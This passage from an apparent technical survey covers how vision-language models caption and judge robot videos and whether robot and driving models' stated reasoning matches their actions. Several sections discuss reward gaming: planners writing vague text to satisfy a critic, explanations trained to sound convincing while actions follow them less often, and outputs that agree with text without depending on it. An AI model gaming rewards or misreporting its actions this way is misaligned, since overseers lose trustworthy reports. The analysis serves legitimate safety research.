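|---|---|
| The right arm acts | Match |
| The object is a blue cup | Match |
| The cup starts next to the sink | Omission |
| The gripper grasps the cup | Match |
| It holds the cup by the handle | Contradiction (the caption has the rim) |
| The cup slips once and the gripper grasps it again | Omission |
| The arm lifts the cup | Match |
| The arm carries the cup to the left | Partial match ("sideways") |
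| The arm sets the cup down | Match |
| The cup ends up upright on the tray | Partial match ("upright" is missing) |

The robot never pushed the tray, so one of the caption's five steps is a hallucination, and the anti-hallucination score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Consistency is (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75, and coverage is 6/10 = 0.60. The overall score is 0.72.

This score should not be used on its own, because two of its three parts do not penalise omissions. A caption that got one of the ten facts right and left out the rest would score 1 for consistency, 0.1 for coverage and 1 for anti-hallucination. Its mean would be 0.70, almost the same as that of the much fuller caption above.

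The overall score also weights all facts equally. If the example caption had reported the slip, its score would have risen only from 0.72 to 0.77, although a supervisor might care about the slip more than about everything else in the list. A developer can fix this by reporting separate scores for the most important facts, such as the object, the outcome and any failure.

Hu and colleagues count only invented actions as hallucinations, because their lists include every action but not every true detail. A colour or position missing from the list could still be correct. As a result, if a caption invented a crack in the cup, the crack would not count as a hallucination.

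### How well models describe robot videos

Hu and colleagues tested five general VLMs and one of their own, RoboFine-VLM, which they fine-tuned on 47,159 human-checked descriptions. In the table, only the first column of scores is for captions the models wrote with the robot's instruction as an input.

| Model | Overall, with instruction | Overall, video only | Consistency, video only | Coverage, video only | Anti-hallucination, video only |
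|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFine-VLM | 83.2% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 78.0% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 93.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80.1% | 75.9% | 75.7% | 58.5% | 93.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 80.2% | 73.4% | 72.4% | 63.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.6% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75.4% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 54.3% | 71.6% |

In this test, the best model missed or was vague about more than a quarter of the facts. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

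Every model did better when given the instruction. Without it, more than a quarter of the actions in Qwen3-VL-Plus's captions were invented, compared with about 7% with it. But an instruction reliably matches the video only if the robot did what it was told, which is the problem behind Özdemir and colleagues' tests with false sentences. The video-only score is therefore safer to use when choosing a model to supervise a robot.

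A second test, with 1,030 short questions about the same videos, shows where the models go wrong.

| Topic | Questions | GPT-5.4 | RoboFine-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which arm or hand acts | 52 | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Order of actions | 218 | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Contact and approach | 155 | 60.7% | 69.0% |
| Target object | 85 | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Final position or state | 182 | 59.9% | 65.4% |
| Path and rotation | 211 | 53.1% | 63.0% |
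| Starting position or state | 77 | 49.4% | 68.8% |
| Failures and retries | 14 | 50.0% | 78.6% |

Both models usually identified which arm moved, but were much worse at identifying where it moved and how it turned. In the last row, RoboFine-VLM answered 11 of 14 questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 7, but 14 questions are far too few to show whether either model can report failures.

### Adding joint and gripper readings

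Direction and rotation are hard to judge from a few images, but a robot measures both. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* tested whether these measurements improve captions. The researchers recorded 22 sequences in a simulator while a person steered the arm. The arm opened a door in ten of them and moved a cereal box into one of four bins in the other twelve.

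GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, captioned every twentieth frame, combined the captions in groups of five, and summarised the whole task. The study compared four inputs: images alone, images with joint angles, images with the gripper's position and orientation, and images with both.

Adding the readings did not affect whether the door captions named the right object and action, but it added directions such as "downward" and "upward". In the other task, it helped the model identify the correct bin. The average caption grew from 25.2 to 35.45 words.

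This is good evidence that measurements can supply details that images leave unclear, but the experiment was small. The researchers also prompted the model to refer to the joint angles and hand position, which may account for some of the extra length. Longer captions contain more claims that could be wrong, and the researchers did not count invented details. They report that fine-grained tasks remained difficult to caption accurately even with the readings.

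Yoshida, Kurita and colleagues (2025), in *Generating 6DoF Object Manipulation Trajectories from Action Description in Egocentric Vision*, extracted the paths of objects from videos filmed by people wearing cameras. Giving a model these paths along with the images improved its descriptions of the people's actions, especially the verbs. Li and colleagues found a similar but small effect for robots.

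### The robot's own account and an outside one

A developer can have the robot's own model describe what the robot did, or have a separate model describe it from a recording. The recording can include the robot's internal data or only video.

| Who describes | Evidence available | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own model | Its instruction, its camera images and the movement it chose | Reports the plan as the outcome; repeats its own mistake about an object |
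| A separate model with the robot's data | Camera images, joint readings, the planner's status, sometimes sound | Repeats false entries in the log; misses events between the selected frames |
| An outside model with video only | One or more camera views | Misses weak grasps and hidden contact; confuses directions |

The robot's data can make explanations of its failures more accurate. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts images, depth measurements, sound and the robot's state into text, then prompts a language model to explain what went wrong. On recordings of a real arm, removing the sound lowered the accuracy of the explanations by around 20% for failures in carrying out a step. A microphone can pick up an object hitting the floor outside the camera's view. An ordinary image captioner, BLIP-2, gave the worst results. It described one scene as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen"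 and left out the open fridge and the apple in another bowl.

In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a narrator called RONAR for a mobile home robot. RONAR receives camera images, joint readings and the status of the robot's task planner, including the outcomes of earlier steps. They tested it on 70 recordings of chores with 76 real failures. It explained the failures about 11% more accurately than REFLECT.

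In a separate study, 24 people rated the narrations from 1 to 5. RONAR averaged 4.50 overall and BLIP-2 averaged 1.81. BLIP-2 scored much higher on naturalness (3.25) than on informativeness (1.69), so a caption can sound natural without being informative.

The same work shows how easily a narrator can miss a failure. Recordings had about 1,000 frames each, too many to describe one by one, so the software selected frames in which the image, the joints or the planner's status changed. This selection kept about 250 frames per recording and missed 26% of the failures. Selecting only by changes in the planner's status missed 43%, but used only 12 frames. Selecting only by image motion or only by joint movement missed more than half, with about ten times as many frames.

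The robot's internal data is valuable, but it can mislead. A planner may record "cup placed" because the arm finished its motion, even if the cup fell on the way. Measurements are more trustworthy than status messages. If the fingers are fully closed, they are holding nothing, even if the log and the caption describe a successful grasp. An outside camera is better for checking where the object ended up, because its view does not depend on what the robot was trying to do.

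### Failed actions

Failures are the hardest movements to describe, mainly because models have few examples to learn from. NICO's training data had none. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) notes that most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, and that collecting failures with real robots is slow and unsafe. Researchers therefore create examples of failure artificially.

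Duan and colleagues altered successful runs in a simulator in seven ways: the robot failed to close its gripper, lost its grip, moved the gripper to the wrong place, turned it the wrong way, did not turn it, did the steps in the wrong order, or used the wrong object. This gave them about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks.

Pacaud and colleagues made similar changes in simulation and added recordings of real robots. Since they could not change what a real arm had already done, they either changed the sentence or replaced the last image with the first, so that nothing appeared to have happened. A model can learn from such pairs to notice when a sentence does not fit a video, but it learns much less about what a real slip looks like.

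The next table shows how accurately several systems, including Qi and colleagues' ARMOR, judge whether an attempt succeeded. The last column gives the language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the explanations match the labels.

| System | Recordings | Correct decisions | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA-13B | RoboFail (kitchen tasks) | 64% | not given |
| GPT-4o | RoboFail | 80% | not given |
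| Guardian-8B | RoboFail | 86% | not given |
| Guardian-8B | UR5-Fail (real arm, three cameras) | 77% | not given |
| ARMOR | RLBench (simulated) | 92% | 0.72 |
| ARMOR | ManiSkill (simulated) | 99% | 0.67 |
| ARMOR | Sparrow (real warehouse) | 73% | 0.50 |
| ARMOR | ARMBench (real warehouse) | 73% | 0.70 |

REFLECT is missing from the table because its test included only failures. Human evaluators accepted 88.4% of its explanations when a step had gone wrong and 84.2% when the plan was wrong. Those results come from a simulator that supplied the true identity and state of every object.

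ARMOR's results fell sharply from simulation to real warehouses, even though its training included warehouse data. Detection and explanation need separate scores, because a model can correctly report that an attempt failed but give the wrong cause. An early version of ARMOR correctly judged whether the attempt had failed in 90% of RLBench cases, but its explanations scored only 0.46. Training the model to revise both answers over several rounds, and having it do so, raised the explanation score to 0.72.

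*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 13 models and 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures were accidental rather than deliberate. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a model catches and the share of successes it recognises, so guessing gives 0.50.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. All five detectors built specifically for robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85 on data from its developers' own collections, but it averaged 0.60 on the other sources, where its base model averaged 0.64. Pacaud and colleagues' high scores for Guardian are accurate for their own data but do not carry over to other robots and cameras.

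Balanced accuracy also showed that one detector, RoboFAC-7B, could barely tell successes from failures. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On a balanced set, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

The models did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the test. When the evidence was unclear, it tended to label the attempt a success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside. In another, one camera view made grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers,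 while two other views showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and labeled the grasp a success.

More reasoning did not prevent these errors, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome slightly raised Gemini's average, from 0.773 to 0.797. The force and sound recordings that came with four of the sources might help more with contact, but the test did not use them. Newer models may do better than those in the test, but until someone shows that they judge contact more accurately, a supervisor should check a claim like "the gripper is holding the cup" against the gripper's readings.

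### When a model can act as the judge

Deciding whether an attempt succeeded is the same kind of task as deciding whether a caption matches the facts. Automating either task lets a developer score thousands of recordings without paying people to watch them, but the developer still needs to check the scores against human decisions.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which the judge and a person agree. It can mislead when one answer is much more common. If 90% of the facts in a set of captions are correct, a judge that always answers "match" agrees with people 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

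$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. The judge that always answers "match" has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

*OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that generates robot videos, reports enough detail to calculate kappa. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 100 real clips and agreed with the human label on 33 of the 50 successes and 45 of the 50 failures, or 78 clips in total. Agreement expected by chance is 0.50, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.56, which researchers usually call moderate.

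A developer could use a judge with these error rates to choose recordings for people to review, but not to report failures directly to a supervisor. If a robot succeeded in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 396 attempts as failures, of which only 90 would be real, and it would miss the other ten failures. GPT-5 was biased towards reporting failure here, whereas Gemma was biased towards reporting success, so a developer cannot assume the direction of a judge's bias without measuring it.

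Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may make the same mistake. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared several VLM judges of robot videos and used the consensus of the two that agreed most, though even they agreed only moderately. Combining judges whose errors differ helps only a little. In the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone.

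Human raters also disagree, so a judge's agreement with them means little unless we know how often they agree with each other. *RoboWorM* (2026) measures agreement between its two main human raters before testing VLMs on the same videos, and finds that the VLMs do poorly on fine details of space and time. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), raters first had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight of ten pairs of videos correctly. The pairs had obvious differences, so the quiz could screen out careless raters but could not show whether the others were reliable on close cases.

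Hu and colleagues' evidence for their caption judge looks much stronger, but it is narrower. Ten people ranked the six models' captions for each of the 500 videos, and the average ranks had a correlation of 0.94 with the automatic scores. With six models, this means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, so the scores are good enough to choose between models. The comparison does not show how often the judge labelled an individual fact correctly, which matters if someone wants to know whether a particular caption is true.

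A developer can also make the judge's task easier. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026), people and the judge use the same written scale, and the judge can mark something as unobservable instead of guessing. The judge receives extra frames from the end of the video, where the outcome is visible, and has to cite the frames that support its scores. Software then checks that the cited frames exist, but it cannot tell whether they support the scores. Zhao and Yang (2026) found in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* that status text beside the frames can change a judge's decision, so the judge should not receive the robot's own report.

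If the error rates are known, a developer can correct an average even when individual decisions are unreliable. Let $q$ be the true share of successes, $r$ the share of successes the judge recognises, and $s$ the share of failures it recognises. The share it labels as successes is $m = rq + (1-s)(1-q)$, so

$$q = \frac{m+s-1}{r+s-1}.$$

With GPT-5's rates of $r = 0.66$ and $s = 0.90$, a measured success rate of 49% corresponds to a true rate of about 70%. The same formula works for the share of captions that get a given fact right. It fails if $r$ and $s$ change, and they vary a great deal. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the sources. The developer therefore has to measure $r$ and $s$ again for each new robot, camera and type of task.

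## Measuring whether the robot does what it said

Wu and colleagues introduce a method for checking a robot's movements against its plans. In their example, a robot is told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. It writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, but its gripper then closes on the cream cheese. The plan is correct, so a supervisor who read it would have no warning.

Wu and colleagues call the problem a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness", but they test whether the robot's actions match its written plan, not whether the plan helped produce the movement.

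On the ten LIBERO tasks it was trained on, the policy wrote correct plans every time but completed only 92% of its attempts. In most failures, the robot moved imprecisely or pursued a different subtask from the one it had planned.

In other models, the text is wrong more often than the planned movement. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined MindDrive, a driving model that states a decision about speed and plans a path. The decision and the path conflicted in 66.4% of frames from recorded simulator drives. Judged against what the expert driver did next, the stated decision was wrong in 71% of these conflicts and the path in 13%. A mismatch is a good reason to stop a robot, but it doesn't show whether the words or the movement were wrong.

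### Comparing a sentence with a path

A sentence and a list of waypoints have nothing in common until someone converts them into the same categories. Zhang and colleagues use four: stop, slow, keep and accelerate. A fixed rule, $\Phi$, reads the category from the next three seconds of a path. The path counts as "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as "keep" otherwise. The *say-do gap* is the share of frames in which the stated decision and the planned path fall into different categories:

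$$\text{say-do gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(a_t)\neq d_t\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $d_t$ the stated decision and $a_t$ the planned path. The bracket counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If a car travelling at 8 metres per second plans to reach 10 while its text promises a steady speed, that frame adds 1 to the sum.

The *say-exec gap* replaces the planned path with the one the car actually drove.

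| Model | Text differs from planned path | Text differs from driven path |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| SimLingo | 49.3% | 21.0% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

In five frames of one simulated drive, MindDrive's text said the car would go at a slow or moderate speed, but its planned path had the car speeding up. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames. Some of MindDrive's 83.5% may come from the conversion, because its vocabulary does not fit exactly into the four categories. For example, "maintain a slow speed" could count as either "slow" or "keep".

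Commit2Drive's plan nearly always matches its words, but over the next three seconds the car does something else about half the time. This happens because the model plans again at every step, so the car drives only the beginning of each path. SimLingo's plans match its words less often than Commit2Drive's do, but its driving matches them much better. A person who hears an announcement and then watches the car sees only whether the driving matches the words, so a developer who reports only how often the plan matches can make a model look far more predictable than it is.

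### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

Wu and colleagues try to prevent mismatches while the robot is working. Their method, SEAL, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a check before each subtask:

1. The policy writes its next subtask, such as picking up the soup.
2. It samples up to ten movement sequences for that subtask. Each sequence ends when the policy outputs the token that switches it back to reasoning.
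3. A separate copy of the simulator runs each sequence. It supplies the images the policy needs to continue, and images of the final result.
4. GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, the final images and the text of the subtask. It answers whether the result fulfils the subtask.
5. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

The ten sequences differ because the policy starts each movement from random noise. This variation sometimes makes the robot take the wrong object when there is no check, but it also gives the VLM in SEAL alternatives to choose from.

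The table compares the same kind of policy with and without SEAL. Each figure is an average over ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task, except the figures for tasks that combine skills.

| Test | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, three training sets | 86–92% | 94–97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
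| New camera viewpoint and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills, smallest training set | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations of skills, largest training set | 38% | 53% |

With the new viewpoint, the best alternative to SEAL was a policy that wrote no text, which succeeded in 28% of attempts. The robot succeeded much more often with SEAL, but still failed more than half the time.

SEAL can only choose among the movements that the policy produces. On the smallest training set, the policy rarely produced a good movement for a new combination, and checking did not help. In the viewpoint test, success reached only 45%. Suppose a task has four subtasks and the policy completes 25% of tasks, so it gets each subtask right about 71% of the time. If the ten samples failed independently, at least one would almost always be right, and a perfect checker would raise success to nearly 100%.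 Therefore, either the samples often failed together or GPT-4o misjudged them, and both are plausible. All ten samples start from the same unfamiliar view, so an error about where the soup is can spoil every one. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had trouble judging partly hidden objects and whether the gripper was touching an object.

### What the simulator contributed

The main weakness of these results is how SEAL predicts outcomes. Wu and colleagues ran the candidate movements in copies of the same simulator used for the test. Once a sequence passed, they set every copy to the state it ended in and continued from there. The prediction was therefore the outcome itself, and the robot in effect had up to ten attempts at each subtask, with every failed attempt erased. A real robot can't erase a failed attempt, such as one that knocks over a can.

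The success rates of 94–97% thus show what checking can achieve with perfect foresight. They are good evidence that the policy can often produce a movement that fits its plan and that a VLM can often recognise it, but weak evidence about how a physical robot would perform.

For real robots, Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned world model, which predicts future images from actions, or a detailed digital copy of the workspace. A learned model can wrongly predict the very outcomes SEAL needs to check. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) shows cases in which a model wrongly predicts that the robot will grasp an object, or that a door is closed when it is open. If the predicted image wrongly shows soup in the gripper, the VLM will approve a movement that leaves the soup on the table.

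Time is another problem. Wu and colleagues report that each step takes an average of 347 milliseconds with ten samples and 147 with one. But a single answer from GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds, and a real arm would have to wait for at least one answer before starting each subtask. Unlike the simulated table, a person working beside the robot would keep moving during that wait.

SEAL makes the robot's movements depend on the written plan, which training alone cannot guarantee. If someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan, GPT-4o would approve different movements, even if the word had no effect on the policy. SEAL therefore enforces a wrong plan as strictly as a correct one, so the plan needs a separate check against the instruction.

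### Five checks from the camera image to the path

A subtask such as "pick up the soup" contains one claim about the outcome. A driving model's text often also describes the road and gives reasons for the car's actions. That description can be wrong even when the car does what was announced, for example when it brakes for a pedestrian who is not there. Foutter and colleagues therefore check each link between what the camera shows and what the car plans to do.

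The researchers first tested whether better driving comes with better text. An annotator compared what two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model wrote about 200 driving scenes, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. One version had only learned to imitate examples, while the other had also gone through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers then compared the errors in the paths the two versions planned.

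Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between path quality and text quality inconclusive, which is fair because they divided 200 scenes into several groups, some of them small. The result is still a reason not to treat better driving as a sign of better explanations.

Their own planner writes a scene description, a justification for its next move and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. A complete output passes only if it passes all five checks:

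$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{k=1}^{5} R_k, \qquad R_k \in \{0,1\},$$

where $R_k$ is 1 if the two parts in check $k$ are consistent. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair consistent in about 20,000 scenes from German roads. The planner had trained on American ones.

| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on path alone | Trained with a general VLM judge | Trained with Pinocchio |
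|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Camera image and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Path error | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

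Path error is the average distance between the planned waypoints and those of the recorded drive. In the formal definition, the second check compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini is instructed to compare it with the camera image instead. A justification based on an invented pedestrian therefore fails even if the scene description contains the same pedestrian.

Before reinforcement learning, the planner's justification matched its stated manoeuvre 95% of the time but matched its path only 43% of the time, so a test of the text alone would have found few problems.

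### How Pinocchio trains the planner

Pinocchio is a *critic*, a model that only scores another model's output. Foutter and colleagues built it by training a 4-billion-parameter VLM on 40,000 examples that Gemini had labelled. A quarter of the examples were Gemini's annotations of recorded drives, another quarter came from the planner, and the other half contained deliberate faults. In half of the faulty examples, the researchers replaced one part with text or waypoints from a different scene. In the rest, Gemini inserted a single contradiction.

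During reinforcement learning, the planner produces 16 outputs for each scene, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The score is

$$r = -\text{path error} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\log P_k + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that Pinocchio gives to "consistent" for check $k$. The last term rewards output in the correct format. Because of the logarithm, one bad link outweighs several good ones. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.05, the sum drops to −3.42.

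Compared with training on the path alone, using a specially trained critic raised the share of outputs that passed all five checks from 43.4% to 61.4%, while path error grew by about 4%. Using a general VLM of the same size to score each output against a reference answer raised the share to 57.5%, so much of the improvement did not require a specially trained critic. On American roads, the gap between the two methods was smaller, at 64.8% against 62.4%.

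The better argument for Pinocchio is the row comparing the justification with the path, where it scored 71.1% and the general judge 64.8%. This comparison matters most to someone who wants to know whether the car's actions will match its text. Even after this training, the path still conflicted with the justification in 29% of cases. The general judge did better on both checks that involve the camera image, where Pinocchio was least accurate.

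### How far Gemini's judgments can carry the result

Gemini wrote the reasoning text the planner first learned from, labelled the critic's training examples, and scored the finished planner. If Gemini makes a systematic mistake, the planner can learn it and the evaluation can count it as correct.

Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with those of four human annotators on 100 examples. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 for the image and the justification, 0.74 for the justification and the path, and 0.83 for the justification and the manoeuvre. These figures exclude the 5 to 10 examples per check on which the annotators split two against two, which are probably the hardest ones.

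This is decent support for using Gemini to label training data. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, so it inherits Gemini's errors and adds some of its own. However, the annotators judged examples from the critic's dataset, which contains no planner output from after reinforcement learning. Training against a critic rewards a planner for any text the critic accepts, including text that a person would reject. People would have to judge the finished planner's output to rule out this problem.

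Under Gemini's instructions, a justification counts as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about the movement. A planner could therefore improve its score by writing "the vehicle proceeds with care" instead of "the vehicle slows to a stop". A developer who uses these checks should also measure how often the text makes a claim that the path could contradict.

### The hazard test

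To test the models in rare situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards, such as fires, fallen cyclists and vehicles driving on the wrong side, to 66 images of German roads. They then used Gemini to compare each model's output before and after the change, and to judge whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path changed sensibly in response, and whether the text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

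| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Text and path fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with a general VLM judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path alone | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, based on five scenes against three. Eight tosses of a fair coin split five to three, or more unevenly, 73% of the time, so this result gives almost no reason to think one model is better than the other.

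The difference in paths is better supported. The planner trained with Pinocchio reacted in 21 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 10, but Alpamayo-1.5 is a different model with different training. The planner trained on the path alone started training from the same point as Pinocchio's and reacted in 16 scenes, so the critic can account for only part of the gap.

The low scores are more informative than the ranking. The best model gave a fully consistent response in only 5 of 66 scenes, and in most scenes where its path reacted to the hazard, its text did not properly explain the reaction. Foutter and colleagues note that none of the models had trained on AI-generated images and treat the scores as a rough indication. A test with staged hazards on a closed track would show whether real hazards produce the same failures.

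### Rewarding agreement with a fixed rule

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a simpler method, which NVIDIA used to train its driving model. Software converts the model's planned path into a series of basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the model's text. The consistency reward is 1 if the actions and the text match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if the software cannot extract a recognised decision from the text, so a vague sentence that passes Gemini's check could get no reward here.

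The rule does not check the stated reasons, so "Slow down for the pedestrian" earns the full reward if the car slows, even if there is no pedestrian. NVIDIA therefore adds a second reward, for which a large reasoning model scores the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. A third reward favours safe, smooth paths close to the expert's.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a version of the model with half a billion parameters.

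| Training | Text quality (0–5) | Text-action consistency | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With text reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With text and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With text, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The second row shows the risk of improving a robot's explanations separately from its movements. When the model was rewarded for good text, its explanations scored much higher, but the car followed them less often. A supervisor would have found the new model more convincing even though its explanations had become a less reliable guide to what the car would do.

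Adding the consistency reward solved this problem, according to NVIDIA's own measure, and path error fell too. But a model can become very good at satisfying one particular rule, so a different measure is a useful check. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, selected scenes in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, then recorded which side the planned path ended on.

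| Model | Scenes in which the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on the DriveLM dataset | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, on NVIDIA's dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, released version | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Both models performed at about chance level.

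The measure is crude, so the apparent contradiction with NVIDIA's result may not be real. A car that says it will nudge left around a parked truck, on a road that bends to the right, can do exactly that and still end up to the right of where it started, which would count as a failure. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests turns or lane changes, and for those the endpoint is a good guide. The Alpamayo models may have announced more small nudges. Measuring the path relative to the lane would settle whether the results conflict. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a similar reward for driving through roadworks, with the same weakness. It compares the announced direction with the average curvature of the path, but a car that keeps to its lane on a bend also follows a curve.

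Closer agreement between a robot's text and its actions is not always an improvement. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) notes that the reasoning text of Alpamayo-1.5 is still often wrong after training for consistency, and that wrong text then leads to a wrong plan. The paper proposes an adjustable weight for how strongly the text steers each step of computing the path. Lowering the weight when the text is unreliable might make the car safer, but the text would become a poorer guide to what the car will do.

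### Why a model can agree with its text without using it

All these rewards compare finished text with a finished path. They cannot detect how the model arrived at either. Suppose a network computes a decision $d = h(o)$ from the camera image $o$, and then uses it twice:

$$z = s(d), \qquad a = m(d),$$

where $s$ puts the decision into words and $m$ turns it into a path. If $h$ yields "stop", the text $z$ announces a stop and the path $a$ brakes. The two agree in every scene and earn the full consistency reward, but the path never depends on the text. Deleting the sentence would change nothing about how the car drives.

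Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their five checks are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness as they define it. A planner can pass all five and still compute its path without using the text.

A consistency reward can also change the wrong part of the output, either the plan or the action. If the plan correctly names the soup but the gripper takes the cream cheese, the robot can make the two match by taking the soup or by writing "cream cheese", and both earn the same reward. Only a separate check against the instruction or the scene would reward taking the soup over changing the plan.

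Reinforcement learning creates some pressure for the model to base its path on the text. When a car could pass an obstacle on either side, the model may write "left" in one sample and "right" in the next for the same image. The path can then reliably match the text only if it depends on the text. But in most scenes, the image leaves little choice. If a red light is the only reason to stop, a path computed from the image alone will match the text anyway. The model can also reduce the pressure by always writing "left", which makes the text predictable from the image.

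Zhang and colleagues designed Commit2Drive's training data around this problem. For each recorded scene, software recalculates the expert's route with a different speed profile for each possible decision: stop, slow, keep or accelerate. It rules out decisions that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then learns to produce the right path for each remaining decision. Since the image is the same for every decision in a scene, only the decision can determine which path is correct.

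When the researchers removed these alternatives and trained only on what the expert did, the say-do gap rose from 2% to 25%. With the alternatives, the path followed the decision in at least 99% of frames, even when the researchers forced a different decision on the model, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive.

This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than agreement alone, but the sentence itself does not affect the path. Commit2Drive outputs its decision both as a sentence and as a category with a target value, such as "slow" and the speed to reach, and the planner receives only the category and value. Mentioning a cyclist in the sentence as the reason for slowing down would therefore not change the path.

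## Testing whether the stated reasoning causes the action

Researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive while keeping the camera image the same, which tested whether the decision caused the action and not just whether the two agreed. The same kind of test works on reasoning text. After a policy writes its text, someone changes a statement in it, and the policy computes the movement from the edited text and the original image. If a robot has written "the blue cube is on the left" and someone changes "left" to "right", an arm whose movement depends on the sentence should reach to the right.

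### What a faithful policy would have to do

Foutter and colleagues build their definition of faithfulness on this idea. Their planner writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, then outputs the path $a$. It is faithful if, for any step $k$ and any replacement text $r$,

$$P\big(a \mid o,\, z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\, \mathrm{do}(z_k \leftarrow r)\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} P(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K \mid z_k = r)\; P(a \mid z_K).$$

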